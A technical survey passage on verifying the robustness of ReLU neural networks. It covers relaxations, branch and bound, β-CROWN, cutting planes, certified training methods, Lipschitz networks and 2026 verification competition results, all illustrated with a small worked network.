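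Multi-neuron relaxations find such inequalities automatically. At ε = 1, the possible pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Both ReLUs are linear within each quadrant, so a linear inequality holds on the whole diamond if it holds at the four corners and the origin. The sum h1 + h2 is 2 at two of these points and 0 at the other three, so h1 + h2 ≤ 2 on the whole diamond. Verifiers such as kPoly and PRIMA look for constraints of this kind on small groups of neurons. Each neuron added to a group can double the number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to consider.

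*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a relaxation that also passes the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It is tighter because it bounds a neuron in terms of the separate values that feed into it, instead of their sum z. In the worked network at ε = 1, this gives h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Because the ReLU is convex and both inequalities hold at the corners of the input square, they hold everywhere in it. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2 again.

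Semidefinite relaxations start from a quadratic description. A ReLU satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0. The verifier treats every product of two variables, such as h1·x2, as a new variable. It then requires the table of these products to be positive semidefinite, a property that every real table of products has. This links each neuron to all the others. In the worked network, adding the quadratic equations for the two neurons and rearranging gives

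(h1 + h2 − x1)² + (h1 − h2 − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

It follows that h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2, which is at most about 2.41. The margin is then at least 0.08, which proves robustness at ε = 1, and the provable radius is 1.036. However, Salman and colleagues point out that triangles can be tighter than semidefinite relaxations when a layer has only one neuron.

The greater problem is computing time. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites two to three GPU-hours for SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier, to check a single property. At three hours per property, checking 200 images against nine incorrect labels each would take 5,400 GPU-hours.

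Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce the computation needed for joint constraints by considering only two or three neurons at a time. They score neurons much as a verifier does when deciding where to split cases, and choose the highest-scoring ones from a single layer. For a combination such as h1 + h2, their program computes an upper limit for each pattern of active and inactive neurons and keeps the largest. In the worked network these limits are 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the program would find h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Two neurons require 4 such constraints, three require 20 and four would require 72.

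They added the method to Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 235 minutes per query:

| Initial bounds | Queries solved | Average time on solved queries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly only | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints on a few neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

The full version did better on one network, where it solved all 36 queries and the partial version solved 29. On many easy queries, Marabou was faster with DeepPoly alone. Shmuel and Katz run their method only once, before the first split, because repeating it for every case would take too long.

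### Branch and bound

Branch and bound uses cheap bounds but applies them to smaller and smaller cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, give the standard algorithm, which in outline works as follows:

1. Start a list of cases that contains only the original problem.
2. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on its margin.
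3. If the bound is positive, the case contains no counterexample, so discard it.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and add two new cases to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.
5. If no unstable neuron is left to split and the bound is still not positive, answer "violated".
6. If the list is empty, answer "holds".

In each new case the chosen neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. Once every neuron is linear, the bound is exact, provided the bounding method accounts for the conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. This makes the algorithm complete. In practice, verifiers also use attacks to search for counterexamples, which can end the run much earlier.

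On the worked network at ε = 1, the run goes as follows:

| Case | Bound on h1 + h2 | Bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | ½(x1 − x2) + 1 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | none, proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | −0.5 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | none, proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | 0.5 | none, proved |

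If z1 ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero, and the second can add at most 2. If z1 ≥ 0, the first neuron is exact, but the bound doesn't improve. The worst point has moved to (1, 1), where the second ReLU receives 0 and its upper line still allows an output of 1. Splitting this case on z2 removes that error. The three proved cases cover the whole square, so the network is robust, and the same three cases prove robustness for every ε below 1.25. A separate program can check the proof from the list of cases.

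The choice of which neuron to split greatly affects the running time. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each possible split would raise the bound and picks the best one. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few most promising candidates from such a ranking and computes bounds for them. On one CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues needed an average of about 510,000 branches per property with BaBSR and 208,000 with FSB.

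Ren and colleagues save time by skipping cases. The bound nearly always rises along any path of successive splits, so the depth at which it turns positive can be searched for like a value in a sorted list. Their program jumps ahead by splitting several neurons at once, and goes back if it has gone too far. This reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems with digits and CIFAR-10 pictures.

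### Why the number of cases explodes

Each split replaces one case with two. If no case is proved early, n unstable neurons lead to 2ⁿ cases. Good bounds prevent this on many networks, but the number of cases can grow exponentially even when the property holds by a wide margin.

Suppose a network consists of 20 copies of the worked network, each with its own two inputs. Class B scores the sum of all 40 hidden neurons, and class A scores 50. At ε = 1, class B can reach at most 40, so the true smallest margin is 10. The linear bounds allow each copy to contribute 3 instead of 2, which gives a bound of −10. Splitting one copy into its three cases raises the bound by 1, so a verifier must split 11 copies to make the bound positive, which takes 3¹¹, or 177,147, cases. With the joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 for each copy, the proof needs no splits.

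### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also divide the range of an input. In the worked network at ε = 1, cutting the range of x1 at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes, and linear bounds prove robustness on each. But dividing an input range only narrows the ReLUs' intervals and may leave them unstable. At ε = 1.24, where the smallest margin is 0.02, repeatedly halving the range of x1 produces eight boxes, while splitting on neurons still takes three cases.

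Input splitting works best on networks with few inputs. Halving each of an ACAS Xu network's five input ranges once creates 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and in each box the intervals of all 300 neurons can narrow at the same time. Doing the same for a CIFAR-10 picture would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says that ACAS Xu calls for splitting inputs rather than ReLUs. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

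### β-CROWN

Splitting a neuron creates two cases, one restricted to inputs with z ≥ 0 and the other to inputs with z ≤ 0. The neuron is linear in each case, which bound propagation handles easily. But ordinary bound propagation ignores the restriction and minimizes over the whole ball, including inputs outside the case. Linear-program solvers can include the restriction but are much slower. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN method includes it with multipliers.

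In a case with z ≥ 0, β-CROWN subtracts β·z from the margin, where β is any nonnegative number. This never raises the margin within the case, so the minimum of the new expression over the whole ball is a valid lower bound on the margin in that case. For z ≤ 0, it adds β·z instead.

The third class from the previous section shows the effect. Class C has a constant score of −0.5, and we want to prove that class B beats it at ε = 1. In the case where both neurons are active, the margin is 2·x1 + 0.5. Its minimum over the square is −1.5, at inputs with x1 = −1, where the two neurons can't both be active. With multipliers, the bound becomes the minimum of

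2·x1 + 0.5 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

When β1 and β2 are both 1, all the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, which proves the case.

As with α-CROWN's slopes, a GPU can tune the multipliers in small steps, and every choice gives a valid bound. If l and u are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with all split constraints. If a case contains no inputs, tuning the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, so the verifier can detect and discard the case.

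Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per property. A verifier that solved a linear program for every case averaged 1,021 branches and 2,368 seconds, and timed out on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN with FSB averaged 208,018 branches and 118 seconds, and timed out on 3%.

If β-CROWN stops before the list is empty, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still valid, so the method can be compared directly with tighter relaxations that don't branch. The table gives the share of 200 test images that each method proved robust and its average time per image. The last column gives the share that withstood PGD, which no verifier can exceed.

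| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO (semidefinite) | PRIMA (multi-neuron) | β-CROWN | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 1.0%, 0.1 s | 43.4%, over 20 h | 44.5%, 136 s | 70.5%, 21 s | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix, ε = 2/255 | 23.5%, 0.4 s | 39.6%, over 25 h | 37.5%, 34 s | 41.5%, 50 s | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv, ε = 2/255 | 21.5%, 0.5 s | 32.8%, over 25 h | 38.0%, 344 s | 46.5%, 32 s | 65.0% |

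On these networks, examining many cases with loose, fast bounds worked better than computing one tight bound. In the last row, 18.5% of the images remain undecided.

### Cutting planes

Joint constraints also work well with branching. A cutting plane, or cut, is an additional linear inequality that every actual computation of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 is an example. Cuts can also use the variables a from the mixed-integer encoding, which are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one.

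General mixed-integer solvers are good at finding cuts but slow at branching on large networks. GCP-CROWN (Zhang et al., 2022) uses a commercial solver with branching switched off to generate cuts on the CPU, while the GPU runs branch and bound. Each cut gets a multiplier, as a split constraint does in β-CROWN, so the GPU doesn't have to solve a linear program. On the same 100 CIFAR-10 properties, the average number of branches fell from 208,018 to 2,581 and the average time from 118 to 4 seconds, with no timeouts. On a harder set of 30 properties, GCP-CROWN proved 23, compared with 11 for the best tools in the 2021 competition.

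This approach stops helping when a network is so large that the solver finds no cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses the fact that a proved case contains no counterexample. If the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any counterexample must have at least one of them active. This gives the cut

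a1 + a3 ≥ 1,

which is valid throughout the search and can tighten a bound even before the verifier has split either neuron.

Such a cut is useless in the rest of the same search tree if every remaining case already satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to remove conditions that the proof didn't need. On the worked network, the verifier proved the case with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0. The condition on z1 is unnecessary, because if z2 ≤ 0 then h2 = 0 and h1 is at most 2 whatever the sign of z1. The cut then becomes a2 ≥ 1, which means any counterexample must have the second neuron active. BICCOS drops the conditions that contributed least to the bound, checks that the proof still works, and repeats. It also begins with several shallow search trees that split on different neurons, because a cut from one tree is valid in all of them. It then continues with only one tree.

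Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on sets of properties from the verification competition. The networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

| Properties | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 networks (2022) | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

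The solver's cuts helped only on the small networks. BICCOS proved five or six more properties than β-CROWN on each of the larger sets but left 43 CIFAR-100 properties unsettled. It also reduced the average time on TinyImageNet from 29 to 14 seconds.

### Clip-and-Verify and learned conflicts

A failed bound can still rule out part of a case. For the worked network at ε = 1, CROWN proves that the margin is at least 0.5 − x1. This is positive whenever x1 is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x1 between 0.5 and 1. On this smaller region, both ReLU inputs range only from −0.5 to 2, and the upper lines become

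h1 ≤ 0.8·(z1 + 0.5) and h2 ≤ 0.8·(z2 + 0.5).

Their sum is 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. The margin is therefore at least 0.1, and the proof is complete without a split.

Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, applies this idea throughout branch and bound, with both input and neuron splits. It removes parts of a case that can't contain a counterexample and uses what is left to tighten the limits on hidden neurons. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers say that it reduced problem size and total running time by more than 50% on neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN now combines branch and bound with β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

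NeuralSAT bases its search on conflict-driven clause learning, recording each impossible combination of neuron states as a logical clause. For example, if neuron 1 cannot be active while neuron 5 is inactive, the clause forces neuron 5 to be active whenever the search later makes neuron 1 active, so the verifier does not need to split on neuron 5.

A clause carries the same information as a BICCOS cut but has an effect only when the search has fixed all but one of its neurons. However, clauses are quick to check, and the solver can store many of them. The gain from conflict learning depends on how often the same conflicts recur. In Marabou, Elsaleh and colleagues passed recorded clauses to a SAT solver, which checked them after each round of bound propagation. The speed-up across related queries was at most 1.9 times, much smaller than the speed-up GCP-CROWN achieved with cuts on small networks.

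## How does training make networks provable, and what does it cost?

Better search helps only if a network's bounds are already fairly tight, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them tight. At the usual radii, an ordinarily trained network often has real counterexamples, so it cannot be proved robust. When it has none, the bounds are usually too loose to prove its robustness. Ordinary training does not penalize neurons whose inputs lie near zero, so many ReLUs are unstable, and the errors in the bounds grow from layer to layer. In interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. With one common weight initialization, the absolute weights of a neuron with 1,000 inputs add up to about 36. A ReLU halves an interval centred on zero, so the widths still grow about 18-fold per layer.

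Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst altered version that an attack such as PGD can find. This removes many of the counterexamples. But it does little to tighten the bounds, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows for CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network. The tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and gave the verifier ten minutes per image.

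| Data and L∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Withstood AutoAttack | Certified (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |

In the first row, neither the attacks nor the verifier could settle about seven images in ten.

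### Interval-bound training

Certified training makes the provable bounds part of what the training improves. Ordinary training minimises a loss, usually cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins:

loss = log(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j(x)))

The loss is close to zero when every margin is large and positive, and it grows as any margin falls. A robust network should have a low loss at the worst input in the ball, but finding that input is as hard as verification. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues proposed for training in 2018, instead computes the loss from the interval lower bound on each margin. This verified loss is never below the true worst loss. Interval bounds consist of additions, multiplications and maxima, so ordinary training software can differentiate them and adjust the weights.

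For the worked network at ε = 1, the losses are:

| Margin taken from | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The unchanged input (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| The worst input, such as (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Interval bounds | −1.5 | 1.70 |

To see how training can lower the last figure, suppose that x2 has an adjustable weight w, so that h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2). For any w from 0 to 1, the true smallest margin is still 0.5, but the interval bound is 2.5 − 2(1 + w). Reducing w from 1 to below 0.25 makes the bound positive, and at w = 0 it is exact. But a smaller w also makes the output depend less on x2. At (0, 5), class B scored 5 with the original weight, and the network predicted B. With w = 0.25, B scores only 1.25 and the network predicts the other class, which is an error if B is the right answer. Interval bounds are loose when weights of opposite sign cancel, so training on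 them suppresses such weights, including some that improve accuracy.

If training used the full ball from the start, the huge intervals would make it unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the data. They minimised

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · verified loss,

and lowered κ from 1 to 0 along the way. According to Kaulen and colleagues, later work shortened this schedule by choosing smaller initial weights, which keep the intervals from exploding, and by rescaling the inputs to each layer's ReLUs.

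### Mixing attacks with intervals

The true worst loss is at least the adversarial loss, which is the loss at the input an attack finds, and at most the verified loss. Recent methods aim for a loss between these two.

SABR, from 2023, first runs an attack, then draws a small box around the input the attack found. The box's sides are τ times as long as those of the full ball, and SABR shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the ball. The loss uses interval bounds on this box alone. In the worked network at ε = 1, suppose the attack finds (1, 0) and τ is 0.2. The box then covers x1 from 0.6 to 1 and x2 from −0.2 to 0.2. The interval bound on the margin is 0.1, and the loss is 0.64.

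MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average:

α · verified loss + (1 − α) · adversarial loss

With α = 0.5 the worked network's loss is 1.09, and with α = 0.01 it is 0.49. Neither method's loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. This does not affect soundness, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

The best α depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. At the smaller radius, training only has to tighten the intervals slightly, probably because branch and bound can close the remaining gap. At 8/255, many more neurons can be unstable, so training has to tighten the intervals more.

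### Why looser bounds train better

CROWN's bounds are usually much tighter than intervals, but Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that training with imprecise interval bounds consistently beats training with more precise ones.

De Palma attributes this to intervals being smoother and more continuous than tighter relaxations. The worked network shows the difference. We again use the third class C, with a constant score of −0.5, and compute the lower bound on B's margin over C at ε = 1. Both ReLUs have input limits of −2 and 2, which puts CROWN's rule for the lower slope on the border between 1 and 0. If we add 0.001 to both ReLU inputs, the rule picks 1 and the bound is about −1.5. If we subtract 0.001 instead, it picks 0 and the bound is 0.5. The interval bound is 0.5 in both cases. Training follows the slope of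 the loss in small steps, and the slope on either side of CROWN's jump does not reflect the jump.

Training also changes the network so that the bound is tighter. In the earlier example, the interval error shrinks as w shrinks, so the looseness of intervals on an ordinary network is a poor predictor of their looseness after training. CROWN-IBP starts with tighter, linear bounds for the final layer and switches to pure intervals as ε grows.

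The advantage of intervals may not last. De Palma cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and other work that smooths the loss to make such training easier. If tighter relaxations are hard to train with because of the optimisation, a better optimiser could remove that difficulty.

### Current accuracies

Ladner and colleagues list six MTL-IBP networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition. The table compares them with De Palma's adversarially trained networks. The wide versions have more neurons per layer.

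| Data and L∞ radius | Adversarial training: standard | MTL-IBP, CNN-7: standard / certified | MTL-IBP, wide CNN-7: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23% | 83.54% / 66.04% | 85.37% / 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 57.74% / 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18% | 41.21% / 27.81% | 41.89% / 28.35% |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95% accuracy, though usually with larger architectures than CNN-7. A network trained to be certifiable at 8/255 misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images, compared with fewer than 5% for an ordinary one. Roughly half of that loss already appears with adversarial training, which provides no proofs. The wide network's lower certified accuracy at 2/255 is partly due to timeouts.

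Certified accuracy is low for different reasons at the two CIFAR-10 radii. For networks trained with CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, De Palma reports that 69.03% of images withstood AutoAttack at 2/255 and 63.51% had a certificate. At 8/255 the figures were 36.06% and 34.89%. A perfect verifier could therefore add at most about one point at the larger radius, because nearly all the remaining images have real counterexamples.

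### How much of the progress is real?

Every certified training method has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, and most publications report results for one hand-picked combination. Kaulen and colleagues instead ran 300 automatic trials of each of four methods for every dataset and radius. They kept every combination that no other trial of the same method beat on both measures. The table compares some of their CIFAR-10 results with those from earlier publications, giving standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

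| Method | 2/255, earlier | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, earlier | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 52.59 / 35.09 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 55.11 / 33.77 |
| SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 55.29 / 34.49 |

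Poor tuning had hurt the older methods' results. Both IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when the ordinary loss kept more weight for longer, a feature that later implementations had dropped. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) had already found that the claimed advantage of recent methods falls sharply once the older ones get a fair training schedule and well-chosen settings.

The newer methods remain clearly ahead at 2/255, while the four methods are nearly equal at 8/255. Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen only slightly, from 34.97% for an IBP network in 2021 to 35.49% for the competition network of 2026. Standard accuracy has risen more, from 48.94% to 57.19%.

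Even these figures somewhat overestimate the results to expect on new pictures. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using results on the test set, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they chose settings using separate pictures, the test set results were almost always worse.

### Learning from a robust teacher

De Palma's method trains a certifiable network, the student, to match the features of an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. Features are the values that enter a network's last layer. The student minimises its usual mixed loss plus a penalty for the distance between its features and the teacher's features for the unaltered picture. The penalty uses the student's features at the input an attack found, widened towards their interval bounds by the same α as in the main loss. This pushes the student to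 match the teacher's features throughout the ball.

The table gives averages over six training runs with CC-IBP, which mixes the margins instead of the losses.

| Data and L∞ radius | Without teacher: standard / certified | With teacher: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
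| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the variation between runs. The other gains are small but consistent, and they come from teachers whose certified accuracy is far lower than their students'. Ordinarily trained teachers gave worse results, so the teacher's robustness matters. A more accurate teacher with a different architecture did not help on TinyImageNet. The extra training time was modest on CIFAR-10, where the teacher took 37 minutes and the student about four and a half hours on one GPU.

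### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Another approach limits how fast the output can change with the input. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the margin, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most K·d, so a network with margin m at x0 is robust within a radius of m/K. Computing this certificate requires only one run of the network and a division.

A small valid K is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid K, but the product can be far too large. In the worked network, each of the two linear layers can double an L∞ distance, so the product is 4 and the provable radius is 2.5/4 = 0.625, the same as with intervals. The true constant is 2, which gives the exact radius of 1.25. The product is too large because the two layers can't both double the same change. The output layer doubles a change only if both neurons move equally, but raising x1 and x2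 together by 0.1 raises x1 + x2 by 0.2 and leaves x1 − x2 unchanged.

In the L2 norm, the product of the layer constants is exact for this network. The first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the output layer stretches by at most √2, so the product is 2 and the provable radius is 1.25, compared with 1.036 for CROWN. The first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector. In a network made of such matrices, multiplying the layer constants loosens the bound only a little.

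*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this idea to build networks with up to 2 billion parameters, when most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million. Other methods usually train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one, which takes a lot of computation. LipNeXt keeps the matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a small rotation at each training step. A few terms of a series approximate the rotation, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. LipNeXt also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with one-pixel shifts of some channels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

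| Data | Parameters | L2 radius | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated pictures | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated pictures | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues list 14.2% as the best earlier certified accuracy for ImageNet at radius 1. The smaller L2 radius, 36/255, is easier. On CIFAR-10, a change of that size spread evenly over all 3,072 values moves each by only 0.65 brightness levels.

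L2 and L∞ results are hard to compare, but one of these rows allows it because, on CIFAR-10, the L2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the L∞ ball of radius 1.95/255. The 512-million-parameter network therefore has certificates for 55.8% of images at an L∞ radius close to the 2/255 used in the earlier tables. This share is ten points lower than the MTL-IBP network's, but its standard accuracy is nine points higher.

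### Is the accuracy loss inherent?

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Singh and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but useless, and if classes overlap, the Bayes error limits what any robust classifier can achieve. Yet the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at 8/255.

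The adversarially trained networks suggest that much of the lost accuracy comes from the need for a proof. At 8/255, De Palma's teacher was 23 points more accurate than its student on unaltered images, and it withstood AutoAttack more often (41.62% against 36.80%). The attacks may have missed counterexamples for some images. Still, the same architecture can probably be both more accurate and more robust than the networks we can currently certify. This may not hold at large radii, where *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that pure IBP training protected against attacks better than a strong form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

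Certified accuracy at 8/255 stayed nearly constant for five years, but a different architecture has already exceeded that level. SortNet, a network whose layers cannot increase L∞ distances, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy there, with a standard accuracy of 54.84%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.94% of images, well below MTL-IBP.

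The amount of training data also matters. Without extra images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, a sign of overfitting. Adding images from a generative model raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9% and its standard accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%. Since both rose together, at least these networks had not reached the limit of any inherent trade-off between the two.

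## How large a network can be verified today?

How hard a network is to verify depends mainly on how many of its neurons are unstable on the ball, which depends on the radius, the number of inputs that can change, the architecture and the training. Researchers usually describe a network's size by its number of parameters, the weights and biases that training adjusts, but this number is a poor guide to the difficulty of verification.

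The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, a classifier of ImageNet photographs with 138 million parameters. Its 18 questions range from changes to a single input value to changes to all 150,528 of them. A single changed value affects very little of the network at first. VGG16's first layer reads 3-by-3 windows and has 64 neurons at each position, so the change reaches at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. All the others keep a fixed value. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, while some much smaller networks defeated it:

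| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84.4% |
| Traffic signs (mostly binary weights) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 80.0% |

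On two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, it solved only 61.5% of the questions. Time limits explain only part of the contrast. VGG16 had an average of 20 minutes per question and CORA had 30 seconds, but the traffic sign networks had eight minutes.

Whether α,β-CROWN can verify VGG16 depends on the property being checked. Singh and colleagues tested it on L∞ balls around test images, with a 1,000-second limit and an 80 GB GPU. It timed out on VGG16 and ran out of memory on ResNet50, which has about a fifth as many neurons. Scepter computed DeepPoly bounds for both networks, but these prove robustness only if they are tight enough.

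Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in difficulty. The ReluSplitter benchmark takes older verification problems and rewrites the networks so that stable neurons become unstable. To see how this is possible, consider a neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. It is always active and outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable, so a verifier has to approximate them or split cases. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, which also includes some of the original networks. PyRAT, the tool that came third overall, solved 78.3%.

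### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, is the main source of comparable results. The 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues ranks seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track, and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. Those 24 benchmarks contain 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Participants vote on the benchmarks, and those supported by at least half of the teams enter the main track. Six others, with 245 instances, formed an extended track.

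The organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Teams can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, or one with fewer processors and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Tools get no extra points for speed. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

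| Tool | Place | Score (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92.1%) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79.4%) |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78.2%) |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46.0%) |

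The totals look better than they would with a more even mix of problems. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and the top two tools solved all of these. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 90.9%. The results for individual benchmarks vary much more:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | SuperSimple |
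|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 100% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| VGG16 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | none |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 17.5% |
| CORA | 180 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 16.5% |
| Certified training | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 18.3% |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent, running mostly on Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and α-CROWN-style slope tuning with its own branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track.

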